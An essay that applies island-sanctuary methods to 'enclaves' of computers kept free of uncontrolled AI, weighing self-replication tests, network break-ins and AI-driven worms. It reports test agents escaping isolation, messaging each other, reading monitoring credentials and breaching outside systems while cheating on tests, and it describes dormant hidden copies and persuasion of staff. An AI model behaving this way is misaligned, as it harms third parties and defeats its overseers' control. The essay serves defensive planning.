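Sanctuary planners know which animals they have to stop and roughly how far each one can swim, climb or dig. Someone planning an enclave, meaning a set of computers, a facility or a region kept free of uncontrolled AI, would know much less about the intruder. There is no well-documented case of an AI system that escaped and kept running after people tried to stop it. The evidence comes from laboratory tests, accidents during those tests, and ordinary malware that got into isolated networks.

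### The scenario

An AI model consists of a large file of numbers, called weights, and the software that runs it. Anyone who copies the file has another copy of the model. An AI agent is a model that can also take actions, such as running programs or logging in to other computers.

In the scenario, agents are running on many machines and nobody can correct them or shut them down. Some use computers whose owners haven't noticed, and others rent computers under false names. Investigators find and delete some copies, but the rest make new ones.

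RAND, an American research organisation, used a version of this in a crisis exercise. The participants first responded to a cyberattack. About a week later in game time, they learned that uncontrolled AI agents were behind it and were spreading through the world's digital infrastructure, for no known reason. They then had to advise the president.

Such agents need not be smarter than people or hostile to them. A criminal group might release one and lose control of it. The agents' aims would still affect where they went. An agent looking for somewhere to run would target powerful computers, while one trying to cause damage might target a power station's controls.

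### Three sizes of enclave

| Enclave | What it protects | What still has to cross the boundary |
|---|---|---|
| Isolated network | Records, backups or the controls of a machine | Software updates, data files, repair staff and their equipment |
| Facility, such as a hospital or power station | A service that people depend on | All of the above, plus new equipment, visitors' phones and suppliers' remote connections |
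| Region | Power, food, communications and government for its residents | Trade, travel and most communication |

One organisation usually owns every device on an isolated network and can list them all. But isolation protects only what is on the network. If a hospital's scanners and drug pumps are outside it and stop working, the hospital can't treat the patients who need them, even if its patient records are safe.

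A region could supply its hospitals and repair their equipment, but residents would own most of the devices there. If 100,000 residents had three devices each, someone would have to account for 300,000 private devices.

None of these enclaves has to ban AI altogether. A hospital could keep using a model that its staff can correct and switch off, although an uncontrolled AI that got in could also run on the hospital's computers.

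Little seems to have been published on enclaves of this kind. The essay *Hardening against AI takeover is difficult but we should try* discusses a related RAND proposal for safeguards to protect American infrastructure from attacks by a future superintelligence, an AI far more capable than people. The essay points out that such a defence, if it worked, would also stop people who misuse such an AI, whereas making the AI itself safe would not.

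That is an advantage, but resisting attacks is a different aim from keeping a place free of intruders. A power station might withstand every attempt to shut it down while a copy of the AI ran on its office computers. There also doesn't seem to be a detailed published comparison between escaped AI and invasive species.

### Whether AI can copy itself to new machines

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, built the RepliBench tests in 2025. RepliBench divides self-replication into four parts: obtaining the model's weights, obtaining computers, copying the model onto those computers, and staying there.

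According to AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, the best model of early 2023 succeeded less than 5% of the time on 11 of the 20 tests. By summer 2025, two models succeeded more than 60% of the time. They were better at obtaining money and computers than at copying themselves and staying in place. AISI judged that models were unlikely to succeed in real conditions, partly because they would have to complete the steps in sequence without anyone noticing. An agent with an independent 60% chance of completing each of four steps would complete all four 13% of the time.

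In *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate*, Air, Volkov and colleagues (2026) tested the steps together. They worked with Palisade Research, which studies dangerous AI capabilities. In each run, they told an agent to break into a deliberately weak server, copy a model onto it and start the copy.

Qwen3.6-27B, a model whose weights anyone can download, produced a working copy of itself in 16 of 48 runs, excluding runs in which it refused the task. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 had to copy a Qwen model instead, because its own weights were on Anthropic's servers, and it succeeded in 29 of 36 runs. A version released nine months earlier succeeded in two of 36. Claude's result measures its skill at breaking into computers and installing a model, and doesn't show that it could have copied itself.

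The researchers also tested whether copies could make further copies. After a single instruction, Qwen3.6-27B spread from a machine in Canada to others in the United States, Finland and India in 2 hours 41 minutes. This was a single demonstration, so it doesn't show how often such a chain would succeed. In a separate series with a larger Qwen model, the success rate fell from 19% on the first server to 9% on the second and 6% on the third.

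Even a 6% success rate could be enough for the AI to spread, because a copy that fails can try another machine. If each copy tried 17 machines before someone deleted it, it would leave about one successor on average, and the number of copies would hold steady. At an hour per attempt, 17 attempts would take less than a day, whereas Air and colleagues cite a median of ten days for companies to detect an intruder.

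This calculation is weakest on the supply of suitable machines. The researchers gave the agents the address of each target, planted a vulnerability in it and left out the defences a real company would have. They think the main obstacle outside the laboratory would be finding servers that are powerful enough, reachable and easy to break into.

Futurism's *Be Fruitful and Multiply* quotes O'Reilly, a security expert who took no part in the study. He pointed out that malware has copied itself for decades, but said that as far as he knew, nobody had yet used an AI model running on the infected machines to do this outside a test.

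### Breaking into a well-built network

The servers in the Palisade study were easy targets, but AISI has since tested models on a much harder one. It worked with the security firm SpecterOps for five months to build a simulated company network called Zero Energy. Unlike AISI's earlier networks, Zero Energy had no deliberate way in.

AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that these two OpenAI models took over the network in every completed run, without human help. An earlier OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, never did. Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, gives the figures:

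| Model | Successful runs | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

AISI's chief executive said the institute had expected the network to withstand attack for much longer. A model had first completed the institute's simulation of an attack on a small, weakly defended company only in April 2026.

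The test was easier than a real attack in some ways. OpenAI's safeguards against hacking were off, and Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) notes that no security team was watching and that a setup error gave the model a head start. The result is therefore strong evidence about an unwatched network, but much weaker evidence about one whose staff look for intruders and respond. Those staff would have little time, since half of GPT-6.2 Astra's runs finished within 15.4 hours.

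An agent that succeeded in 12 runs out of 12 could also still fail sometimes. With a true failure rate of 22%, it would succeed 12 times in a row about one time in 20. But it can try again for $168, so it doesn't need to succeed every time.

### Agents that got out of their tests

In 2026 several companies disclosed that AI agents had entered other organisations' systems during tests. The most serious case involved OpenAI and Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data.

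OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) explains that the company ran its agents on isolated machines with no general internet access. The machines could still fetch software through a shared internal service that was connected to the internet. The agents found ways to send internet requests through this service and to leave messages for one another on it.

An agent first reached the internet on 26 May. A team at OpenAI noticed some of this activity within days, but the people who handled a security incident in July did not know how much it mattered. They blocked one route and rebuilt the service, clearing the messages. On 8 July, the day OpenAI recorded the rebuilding as complete, agents got back onto the internet and set up a new message board. They broke into Hugging Face over the next few days. A security alert on 19 July led OpenAI to stop the runs.

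Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the agents ran their own code on 41 Hugging Face servers. They also read 956 stored secrets inside OpenAI, including credentials for a tool that monitors the company's systems. An intruder with such credentials might be able to interfere with efforts to find it.

The agents' main motive was to cheat by finding answers to test questions, so an agent can become an intruder without trying to escape. Of the tasks they discussed on the message board, 93% came from a group that no OpenAI model had ever solved.

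Anthropic then reviewed 141,006 of its own test runs and found that six had led to break-ins at three organisations, according to *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). The company had told the model, Claude, that it was in a simulation without internet access, but an error had left the machines online. No instance of Claude tried to copy itself elsewhere.

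In one run, Claude published a malicious software package on a public site. The site's security system removed it after about an hour, but by then 15 real systems had installed it. One belonged to a security company, and Claude used credentials from that system to get further into the company's network.

Six runs in 141,006 is about one in 23,500, a low rate that still produces incidents at a company with so many runs. Anthropic found all three incidents in late July, though the earliest dated from April. Neither of the two affected organisations it had reached had noticed anything. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* reports that a larger review found four cases, all in tests built by the same outside company.

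Meta has disclosed a similar case. AISI has also tested for this behaviour in simulations, and its *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) found that the model attempted attacks outside its instructions more often than two earlier OpenAI models did. A supply-chain attack reaches its target through software or a supplier that the target trusts, so it could get into an enclave that refuses all connections from unknown sources.

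None of these agents was an uncontrolled AI as defined here, because the companies owned the computers the models ran on and could stop the models once they understood what was happening. But people took between days and months to find out, and an agent that had copied itself elsewhere in that time might have been much harder to stop.

### What a model needs in order to run

A running model needs somewhere to store its weights, enough memory to hold them while it works, a processor to do the calculations, and electricity. A rough estimate of the memory is:

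memory in gigabytes = billions of weights × bytes per weight

Engineers can shrink a model by storing each weight less precisely, usually at some cost in quality:

| Weights in the model | 2 bytes each | 1 byte each | Half a byte each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 27 billion | 54 GB | 27 GB | 14 GB |
| 122 billion | 244 GB | 122 GB | 61 GB |
| 1 trillion | 2,000 GB | 1,000 GB | 500 GB |

The model also needs some memory for the text it is processing. In the Palisade study, the 122-billion-weight model took up about 119 GB and ran on two data-centre graphics processors with 80 GB of memory each. The 27-billion-weight model needed only one of these processors, and a compressed version would fit on a powerful home-computer graphics card.

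Graphics processors matter mainly for speed. A computer has to read the model's weights from memory for each token (a word or part of a word) it produces. An ordinary desktop that reads 50 GB a second could therefore produce at most about four tokens a second from a 14 GB model, which is very slow for an agent that has to work through long documents.

Some models use only a fraction of their weights at a time. Qwen3.6-35B-A3B has 35 billion weights but uses about 3 billion for each piece of text. At half a byte each, those 3 billion weights take up 1.5 GB, so the same desktop could in principle produce about 33 pieces a second. In the Palisade study, this model copied itself in four of 31 runs on a data-centre processor. A compressed copy on an office computer would probably do worse, but a planner still shouldn't assume that only machines with special processors can host an agent.

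The need for electricity is a small obstacle to an uncontrolled AI. A large data-centre graphics processor draws up to about 700 watts, so two use about as much as a small electric heater. Someone might notice the extra load on an isolated network with a few machines, but not in a hospital.

A model that is already on a suitable machine can run without a network connection. Unless someone carries it, it needs a connection to arrive, spread or act on anything outside. Sending a 119 GB model file takes about 16 minutes at a gigabit a second and 11 days at a megabit a second. A person can carry the same file on a memory card smaller than a fingernail.

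### Hosts and relays

An agent's model can run on a different machine from the program that carries out its commands. A small program on a cheap device can pass information to a model elsewhere and act on the replies. A host is a device that can run the model, and a relay is a device that can only pass messages to and from a host.

| Device in the enclave | Could it host a capable model? | Other uses to an intruder |
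|---|---|---|
| Server with data-centre graphics processors | Yes, including large models | Relay |
| Gaming computer or graphics workstation | Yes, smaller models | Relay |
| Ordinary office computer | Possibly a compressed model, slowly | Relay |
| Phone | Only much smaller, less capable models | Relay |
| Router, printer, camera or industrial controller | No | Relay, and some control physical equipment |
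| USB drive or memory card | No | Carrying the weights or a small program |

Cutting the enclave's outside connection disables a relay but not a host. A relay can be a legitimate service, like the one at OpenAI that passed on the agents' internet requests. A staff member who follows instructions in a convincing email can also act as a relay, with no device inside the enclave.

The list of possible hosts will go out of date as small models improve. Qwen3.5-35B-A3B took full control of the target server in 36% of its 25 runs and never produced a working copy. Its successor, which is the same size and needs the same hardware, took full control in 81% of its 31 runs and produced a working copy in four (13%). The difference in working copies could be luck, but the difference in break-ins is too large for that.

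### How isolated networks became infected

People have kept important computers off the internet for decades, and malware has still reached some of them. The best-known case is Stuxnet, discovered in 2010, which damaged equipment at Iran's uranium enrichment plant at Natanz even though the plant's control systems had no internet connection. Stuxnet could spread on USB drives, and the first organisations it infected included Iranian engineering firms, so a contractor may have unknowingly carried it in.

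In 2008 malware got into the American military's classified network from an infected USB drive plugged into a laptop at a base in the Middle East. Removing the malware took about 14 months, and the Pentagon temporarily banned USB drives.

Staff at the Davis-Besse nuclear plant in Ohio thought a firewall protected their network. In January 2003, when the reactor was already shut down, a worm came in through a contractor's connection that bypassed the firewall. It disabled a safety display for nearly five hours.

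Suppliers can also bring in malware with their products. In 2014 researchers reported that attackers had hidden malware in software from three makers of industrial equipment. An engineer who downloaded the software from the maker's website and took it into a plant would have been following normal practice.

In 2021, the security company ESET reviewed the 17 known sets of malicious tools for attacking isolated networks and found that all of them used USB drives. This shows the usual route but not how often isolation fails, because nobody publishes a count of the isolated networks that stayed uninfected, and some infections have probably gone unnoticed.

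A full AI model is much harder to smuggle in than these programs were. Stuxnet was about half a megabyte, so the 119 GB model is more than 200,000 times larger. But Stuxnet worked inside the plant without instructions from outside, and an uncontrolled AI could write a small program that does the same. If it sent in only that program, it could damage the enclave without any AI being inside.

### Removing uncontrolled AI everywhere

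An enclave would be unnecessary if people could remove the AI from the rest of the world. Vermeer (2025), in *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI*, a paper for RAND, examines three drastic ways of trying:

- a high-altitude electromagnetic pulse, in which a nuclear explosion far above the ground damages electronics below
- a shutdown of the global internet
- specialised AI tools that would fight the uncontrolled AI

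According to the findings summarised in Deep News' *No "Ultimate Weapon" Against AI?* (2025), none of the three is reliable, and all would be very hard to carry out and could do catastrophic harm to everyone else.

Each would also leave some of the AI running or create a new problem. An electromagnetic pulse would damage hospitals and power grids, including any in an enclave without shielding, and might miss well-protected data centres. An internet shutdown would cut off relays, but AI on host machines could keep running and spread again when the connection returned. The specialised tools would have to get into millions of privately owned machines, and people would need to be sure they could switch the tools off afterwards.

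Vermeer calls the paper preliminary, and it covers only measures that one actor could in principle take quickly against an AI about to cause a catastrophe. It therefore doesn't settle whether a slower, cooperative campaign could work. Governments could help owners clean their machines, control sales of powerful processors and require data centres to check their customers. Over several years, these measures might leave an uncontrolled AI with few good places to run.

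Such a campaign would still have to find copies that were not running. A search for unusual network traffic or heavy processor use would miss a file on an unplugged drive. If the AI was based on a public model, people could also download the weights again, even after every running copy had been deleted. In some of Palisade's runs, the agent downloaded the model from Hugging Face instead of copying it from its own machine.

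## Applying the sanctuary procedures to an AI enclave

If people can't remove uncontrolled AI from the rest of the world, enclave managers would have much the same jobs as sanctuary managers. They would have to choose a site, clear it, close the boundary, check what comes in, find and remove intruders, and keep paying for this work. The biggest difference is speed, because a rat needs weeks to breed while software can copy itself in under an hour.

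### Choosing what to protect

Sanctuary planners start with the distance to the nearest predators. An enclave's planner would instead start by listing the connections, people and deliveries that cross its boundary, because the risk depends on how many there are. Distance matters little on a network, where a test model copied itself from Canada to India in three steps.

In a guide for operators of power, water and similar services, the Australian Cyber Security Centre (2026) advises them to identify the smallest set of systems that can deliver the service, then record every connection to that set, including suppliers' remote access. NCSC New Zealand's *Advice for isolating vital systems* (2026) carries the same guidance. The Australian guide was written with human attackers in mind, but an inventory of connections is just as useful against AI.

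A control network may look separate but still depend on the office network for its clock signal, login checks or backups. The builders at Kaʻena Point in Hawaii similarly missed an opening when they fenced over a culvert they wrongly believed was blocked. The guide recommends disconnecting all the vital systems at once as a test, because testing them one at a time can miss dependencies.

Large sanctuaries need less fence per hectare, but this advantage of size doesn't carry over to an AI enclave. An enclave with four times the staff and machines probably has about four times as many phones, deliveries and updates crossing its boundary, though it can produce more of what it needs on site.

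### Clearing the machines

Sanctuary managers finish the fence before they use poison. An enclave's managers should likewise disconnect the machines before cleaning them, or new copies of the AI could arrive during the work. Gruetzemacher (2026), in *AI Loss of Control Incident Management*, separates containment, which stops an AI from operating freely, from neutralisation, which eliminates it. Lifting containment before neutralisation is complete would let any surviving copies operate freely again.

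Computers are in one respect much easier to clear than a forest, because staff can list them, switch them off and erase them. The Australian Cyber Security Centre (2025) advises operators to keep spare equipment and tested, offline copies of their software and settings, so they can rebuild vital systems completely.

Ordinary cleaning can fail, though. CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, has warned of malware called FIRESTARTER that infects certain Cisco firewalls and can survive updates and restarts. Cisco Talos, the company's security research group, explains that when the firewall receives a normal restart command, the malware saves a copy of itself and changes the startup list so that the copy will run. Unplugging the firewall removes the malware, because the power goes off before it can save a copy. CyberScoop reports that firewalls infected before their owners installed the security updates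 may still contain it.

The calculation for the last few rats on an island also applies to rebuilding an enclave's machines. Suppose an enclave has 1,000 machines and each rebuild has an independent 1 in 1,000 chance of leaving an intruder behind. The chance that every machine is clean is then only 37%. Raising that to 95% would require a failure rate of about 1 in 20,000 per rebuild.

Waiting to see whether anything survived would also work less well. Rats that survive poisoning breed until someone notices them, but a file on an unplugged drive can stay inactive for years. Gruetzemacher describes a hypothetical AI that splits its weights among many people's devices and leaves a small program to monitor the news and restart it when restrictions seem to be easing.

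Gruetzemacher's surest remedy is to replace the computers and network equipment. A country is unlikely to do this nationwide unless the damage is already enormous, but an enclave with 50 machines could afford it if its managers could find clean replacements.

### Verifying that new hardware is clean

In *Validating the Integrity of Computing Devices*, Diamond, Grayson and colleagues (2022) build and demonstrate a system for checking computers on delivery, using laptops and servers from several manufacturers. The manufacturer lists a computer's parts in a digitally signed record and ties the record to protected hardware in the computer. The buyer checks the signature, then uses software to compare the list with the parts present. Staff can repeat the check while the computer is in use, and other tools check the firmware, the built-in software that starts the machine, for changes.

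This should reveal a drive swapped during shipping. It can't show that the manufacturer was honest, or that nobody had tampered with a part before the manufacturer listed it. Diamond and colleagues also say that most buyers can't readily tell trustworthy products from others.

Looking inside the chips is harder. The most detailed practical inspections grind or etch a chip away and photograph its layers with an electron microscope. This destroys the chip, so inspectors can test only a sample. If 1% of a large batch had been altered, inspectors would have to destroy about 300 chips to have a 95% chance of sampling at least one altered chip.

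They might then fail to recognise it. In *Hardware Trojans from Invisible Inversions*, Dorschel, Walendy and colleagues (2026) studied images of chips from four manufacturing processes and found, in all four, pairs of standard circuit parts that do different things but look the same. They swapped such parts to design a hidden way for an ordinary program to gain full control of a small processor. Better imaging might distinguish some of these pairs, and chip designers can avoid using them with little downside.

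An intruder could make such a swap without entering the factory by altering the design files on their way there. But this is difficult, and an AI that could get in through a supplier's software update would have little reason to try it. For most enclaves, the practical precaution is to buy and store spare equipment before uncontrolled AI is widespread. Those spares would eventually run out, and later purchases would be harder to trust.

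### Closing the boundary and checking what crosses it

Disconnecting an AI enclave's network cable isolates it better than any fence isolates a sanctuary, as long as there is no wireless link or other route. The Australian guide distinguishes physically separate networks, which share no equipment, from networks that share equipment and are divided by software settings. It rates such settings as minimally effective and accepts them only as a temporary measure.

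A barrier that stays connected needs protection itself. FIRESTARTER ran on firewalls meant to keep intruders out, much as ship rats travel along the hood of Maungatautari's fence.

Uncontrolled AI could probably find flaws in connected systems quickly, as animals did with the simulated breaches at Maungatautari. *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms* (Guan, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026) describes an AI-driven worm, a program that spreads by breaking into one computer after another. The researchers built the worm and tested it on a closed network that included three machines with flaws made public only after the worm's AI model was trained. Given published information about those flaws, the worm took full control in 41 of 67 attempts.

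The lesson applies less strongly to a disconnected network, because agents on the internet can't reach it to keep testing it. A flaw may therefore go unexploited until someone carries something in.

Staff would have to carry things in, however. The Australian guide warns that isolated operators will rely more on USB drives, and that the machines that scan them may not receive updates. Scanning can also miss a malicious program that looks like an ordinary update, whereas an inspector who finds a mouse in someone's luggage knows what it is.

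A data diode lets data travel in only one direction. A power station could use one to send out readings without opening a way in, much as the outward-facing hood of a sanctuary fence lets cats leave but not return. A diode wouldn't help with the updates and files the station needs to receive, but managers could check those before dispatch, in transit and on arrival, as in New Zealand. They would also have to make sure their own technicians followed the rules, which some regular visitors to Maud Island did not.

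### Searching for an intruder that can hide its tracks

A rat can avoid a sanctuary's cameras but can't delete the pictures they take. Guan and colleagues could not rely on their computer worm's own records, because the worm could change its code after taking over a machine, so they also checked the machines directly from outside. An enclave would similarly need instruments that an intruder inside couldn't alter, such as separate power meters or a device that only receives copies of network traffic.

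Air and colleagues list several signs that a model is copying itself, including large file transfers, unusual use of graphics processors and network scanning. Any of these should stand out in a water plant's control network, which does the same few things all day, but such transfers and workloads are routine in a data centre that runs AI. The copies in the study also used several transfer methods, so a search for just one method would have missed some copies.

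An intruder that sent in only a small program would leave few of these signs. Sanctuary managers have the same problem with rats that avoid every trap, and they respond by changing methods. An enclave's managers could also erase and rebuild the machines on a schedule, even when they have found nothing. If they did this every 30 days, an intruder that arrived at a random time and stayed hidden would last 15 days on average. Sanctuary managers can't take a similar precaution because repeated poisoning would be far too expensive and would kill too many birds.

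Scheduled rebuilding works only if the stored copies predate the intruder and the rebuild also clears the firmware. Managers would still have to find out how the intruder got in, or it could return by the same route.

### Responding before the first copy

In the tests by Air and colleagues, each copy took 30 to 60 minutes, far less than the median of ten days that companies take to detect an intruder. A simple model shows why this matters. Let *c* be the average time the intruder needs to copy itself to a second machine, and *d* the average time staff or automatic systems need to detect and disconnect it. If both events happen at constant rates, the chance that the intruder copies itself first is:

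*e* = *d* / (*c* + *d*)

This *e* corresponds to the chance of establishment in the model of holding a refuge. The next table assumes *c* is one hour. Its last column shows how rare incursions would have to be for a 90% chance of holding for ten years. All the response times except the ten days are invented.

| Average time to disconnect the intruder | Chance it copies itself first | Tolerable rate of incursions |
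|---|---|---|
| 10 days | 99.6% | 1 every 95 years |
| 1 day | 96% | 1 every 91 years |
| 1 hour | 50% | 1 every 47 years |
| 10 minutes | 14% | 1 every 14 years |
| 1 minute | 1.6% | 1 every 19 months |

Cutting the response time from ten days to one barely helps, because the intruder still has plenty of time. Managers would need to respond within minutes to make much difference, which probably means letting a machine disconnect the network without human approval. Gruetzemacher compares such circuit breakers to automatic halts in stock trading and emergency shutdowns of nuclear reactors, and recommends that they leave the system disconnected if they fail.

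False alarms would then be a problem. If a hospital's circuit breaker cut off the laboratory once a month for no reason, staff might disable the breaker. The hospital could tolerate false alarms better if its vital systems had already passed a test of running without outside connections.

The one-minute figure also assumes that the system can detect every intruder. If one in ten escaped detection and eventually copied itself, *e* would be about 11%, and the tolerable rate would fall from one incursion every 19 months to one every 11 years.

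Slowing the intruder down helps as much as responding faster. If only one attempt in ten succeeded and each took an hour, *c* would be ten hours, and a one-hour response would bring *e* down to 9%. Managers could slow an intruder somewhat by removing powerful processors and giving each machine a different password.

### The chance of holding for ten years

The table below uses the holding model, exp(−λ*eT*), to compare Tawharanui's 4% chance of establishment with two invented values for an enclave:

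| Incursions a year | *e* = 4% | *e* = 50% | *e* = 100% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 14% | almost 0 | almost 0 |
| 1 | 67% | 0.7% | almost 0 |
| 0.1 | 96% | 61% | 37% |
| 0.01 | 99.6% | 95% | 90% |

If intruders always copied themselves before anyone responded, an enclave with even one incursion a year would have almost no chance of remaining secure for a decade. For a 90% chance, it could have only about one incursion a century.

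If managers could reverse 90% of establishments by rebuilding, an enclave with one incursion a decade and *e* at 100% would have a 90% chance of avoiding a permanent establishment, up from 37%. But rebuilding wouldn't undo a theft of medical records or restart a generator the intruder had wrecked, so for some enclaves even a temporary establishment would be as bad as the rats on Big South Cape.

The model also assumes that incursions are independent, but animals arrive in bunches, and software intruders probably would too, because a newly published flaw exposes every machine that has it. New Zealand reduces the risk to kākāpō by keeping them on several islands. Suppose each of two enclaves has a 10% chance of failing. If the failures are independent, the chance that both fail is 1%, but if the same firewall flaw would bring down both, it is 10%. A backup enclave should therefore use different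 equipment and software from the first.

### An intruder that plans and persuades

A rat doesn't study the fence or benefit from what happened to the last rat, but the agents that reached the internet from OpenAI's test machines left messages for one another. Only 44% of the attempts by Guan and colleagues' worm to break into a machine succeeded, but new copies retried the machines that earlier ones had failed to enter. In 15 runs of seven days each, the worm spread to an average of 20.4 of the 33 machines.

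This objection is strong because a barrier's past record may be of little use in predicting the next attempt. But the test also shows that persistence has limits. About a third of the machines didn't receive a copy within the week, even though every machine had at least one known weakness and nobody was defending the network. A better model would probably have reached more machines, since errors in the attack code caused most of the failed break-ins.

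An intruder could also persuade someone to let it in. In *Can Humans Devise Practical Safeguards That Are Reliable*, Vermeer and Heitzenrater reply that even a superintelligence could not be sure of persuading someone, and that trying would risk exposing it. They suggest requiring several people to authorise important actions. They argue that no AI can escape the limits of physics and mathematics, so defenders should build on those limits. They present their argument as a hypothesis that still needs testing.

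Requiring several people to authorise a connection reduces the chance that an AI could obtain one by persuasion. Suppose an AI approaches all 50 members of an enclave's staff and has a 2% chance of persuading each one. If one person could authorise a connection, the AI would have a 64% chance of obtaining it. Requiring any two people would reduce that chance to 26%, and requiring three would reduce it to 8%. In most cases more than 45 people would have refused, and any of them could report the attempt.

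This calculation treats the staff as independent. A forged order from the chief executive might convince most of them at once, so they would need to confirm unusual orders in person. A rule that requires several people also slows urgent work, and staff may start approving each other's requests without reading them.

An intruder is also limited by its need for suitable hardware, but only if no connected machine provides it. In Guan and colleagues' design, copies on weak machines act as relays for a model running on a more powerful infected machine. A single graphics workstation could therefore run the model for intruders throughout a hospital. If the enclave had no such machine and no outside connection, an intruder would have to use slow models or small programs written in advance.

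### What an enclave needs from outside

The most serious objection to the comparison may be that a hospital needs drugs, spare parts, test results and software updates every week, and each of these supplies is another possible route in. A sanctuary also needs money, staff and materials, but its birds find their own food.

The Australian Cyber Security Centre asks operators to be able to keep critical services running for three months without outside connections. Work that computers normally pass between networks would mostly have to be done by hand, so an electricity company might need people to telephone instructions to its substations. Operators with scattered sites or internet-based services may be unable to isolate themselves completely, according to the centre's guide.

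Three months might be enough to get through a cyberattack, but if uncontrolled AI remained outside indefinitely, the enclave's equipment would wear out and known flaws would go unrepaired. An enclave meant to last for years would have to let supplies in, so its quarantine would matter more than its ability to disconnect.

Help might also be hard to get. According to the Australian guide, operators in a crisis are likely to compete for the same suppliers and repair teams. Crowell & Moring's *CISA’s “CI Fortify” Initiative Signals New Expectations for Critical Infrastructure Resilience* reports that under American guidance, operators should plan for unreliable telephone and internet services, and for intruders who may already be inside. When stoats and rats reached two Fiordland islands at about the same time, they stretched New Zealand's response teams. A widespread AI could threaten hundreds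 of enclaves in the same week, so each would need its own responders.

### What an isolated network costs to run

No one seems to have published the yearly cost of a typical isolated network. The nearest figures are for protecting American government secrets. The Federation of American Scientists gives a total of US$9.2 billion for 2005, including background checks, guards and secure computers. A later report from the Federation gives US$11.36 billion for government and another US$1.2 billion for contractors. These totals are old and cover all kinds of classified information, so dividing them by a number of networks would not give a useful estimate.

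A planner can estimate the staffing cost of an AI enclave by counting the people it needs. Keeping one person on duty at all times takes 8,760 hours a year, or nearly five people working 1,800 hours each. If two people have to be present so that nobody can act alone, the enclave needs about ten. At an invented cost of NZ$150,000 per person, they would cost about NZ$1.5 million a year, excluding equipment.

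That is about NZ$73,000 per machine for an enclave of 20 machines and NZ$730 per machine for one of 2,000. Small sanctuaries have the same problem with fixed costs. A small archive could avoid most of the expense by staying switched off and locked away between uses.

An enclave would need upkeep for as long as the threat lasted. Micah Steffenson, who works on protecting critical infrastructure at Idaho National Laboratory, compares the task to a treadmill that will not stop, and wants operators to rethink how they deliver essential services. This gives an enclave's planner a reason to protect fewer things, for example by choosing a pump that works with a hand-operated valve and so needs no security updates.

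Reducing the threat outside would also make an enclave easier to hold, as removing the rats from Rakino seems to have done for the Noises Islands. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (2025) points out that once dangerous systems exist, governments have to control who can run them, because restricting the training of new ones is no longer enough. If such controls cut incursions from one a decade to one a century, the chance that an enclave with *e* at 100% holds for ten years would rise from 37% to 90%. Every enclave would benefit, so governments have a better reason to pay for such controls than any single hospital does.

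### Which enclaves could hold

The easiest enclave to defend is probably an offline archive of records, software and technical instructions. It needs few deliveries, can stay switched off most of the time and doesn't need powerful processors. Staff can keep several copies in different places. Its main weakness is that someone could store an intruder along with the records.

The control network of a water plant or power station is the next best candidate, if staff can run the equipment by hand. Its computers do predictable work, and the operator owns all of them. A hospital would be much harder to defend as a whole, but it could protect a smaller core, such as ventilators, backup power and a printed or offline copy of essential records.

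A data centre that runs AI would be a poor site for the enclave because it contains the hardware an intruder needs, and its normal work could hide the intruder's activity.

A region looks the hardest to defend. If its residents had 300,000 private devices and *e* were close to 100%, each device could let in an intruder no more than once in about 28 million years of use for the region to have a 90% chance of holding for ten years, and no inspection could achieve that. Its defenders could still practise control, as New Zealand does in its unfenced forests, by removing the intruders they find and keeping a few small enclaves for the services they can't risk.

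### How to test an enclave

Planners could start with an isolation drill. A hospital could disconnect its vital core for three days, keeping the normal connections ready to restore, and record every file, part and person that staff had to bring in. The list would show how many routes quarantine has to cover and how long the hospital could last in isolation.

Managers also need to practise deciding when to disconnect and when to reconnect. RAND's *Infinite Potential* reports that participants in its crisis exercise badly needed to know who or what was behind the attack. A similar exercise for enclaves could give players uncertain alarms, tired staff and patients waiting for test results. Players would have to write down their stopping rule before it began.

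The most useful quantity to measure would be *e*, using harmless test programs as researchers used collared rats. Guan and colleagues plan to release their test network but share the worm only with vetted researchers. Those researchers could repeat the experiment with defenders and automatic disconnection in place, and count how often an intruder reached a second machine. Fifteen runs without a single copy would still be compatible with an *e* of almost 20%. Showing that *e* was below 1% would take about 300 such runs.

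Measuring the rate of incursions would take far longer. To show with 95% confidence that an enclave had no more than one every 95 years, managers would need about 285 enclave-years without an incursion, or 100 similar enclaves watched for nearly three years, and would have to be sure they had missed none. If an enclave were safe only when incursions were that rare, its managers would therefore have to rely on a rate that nobody could check before they needed it.
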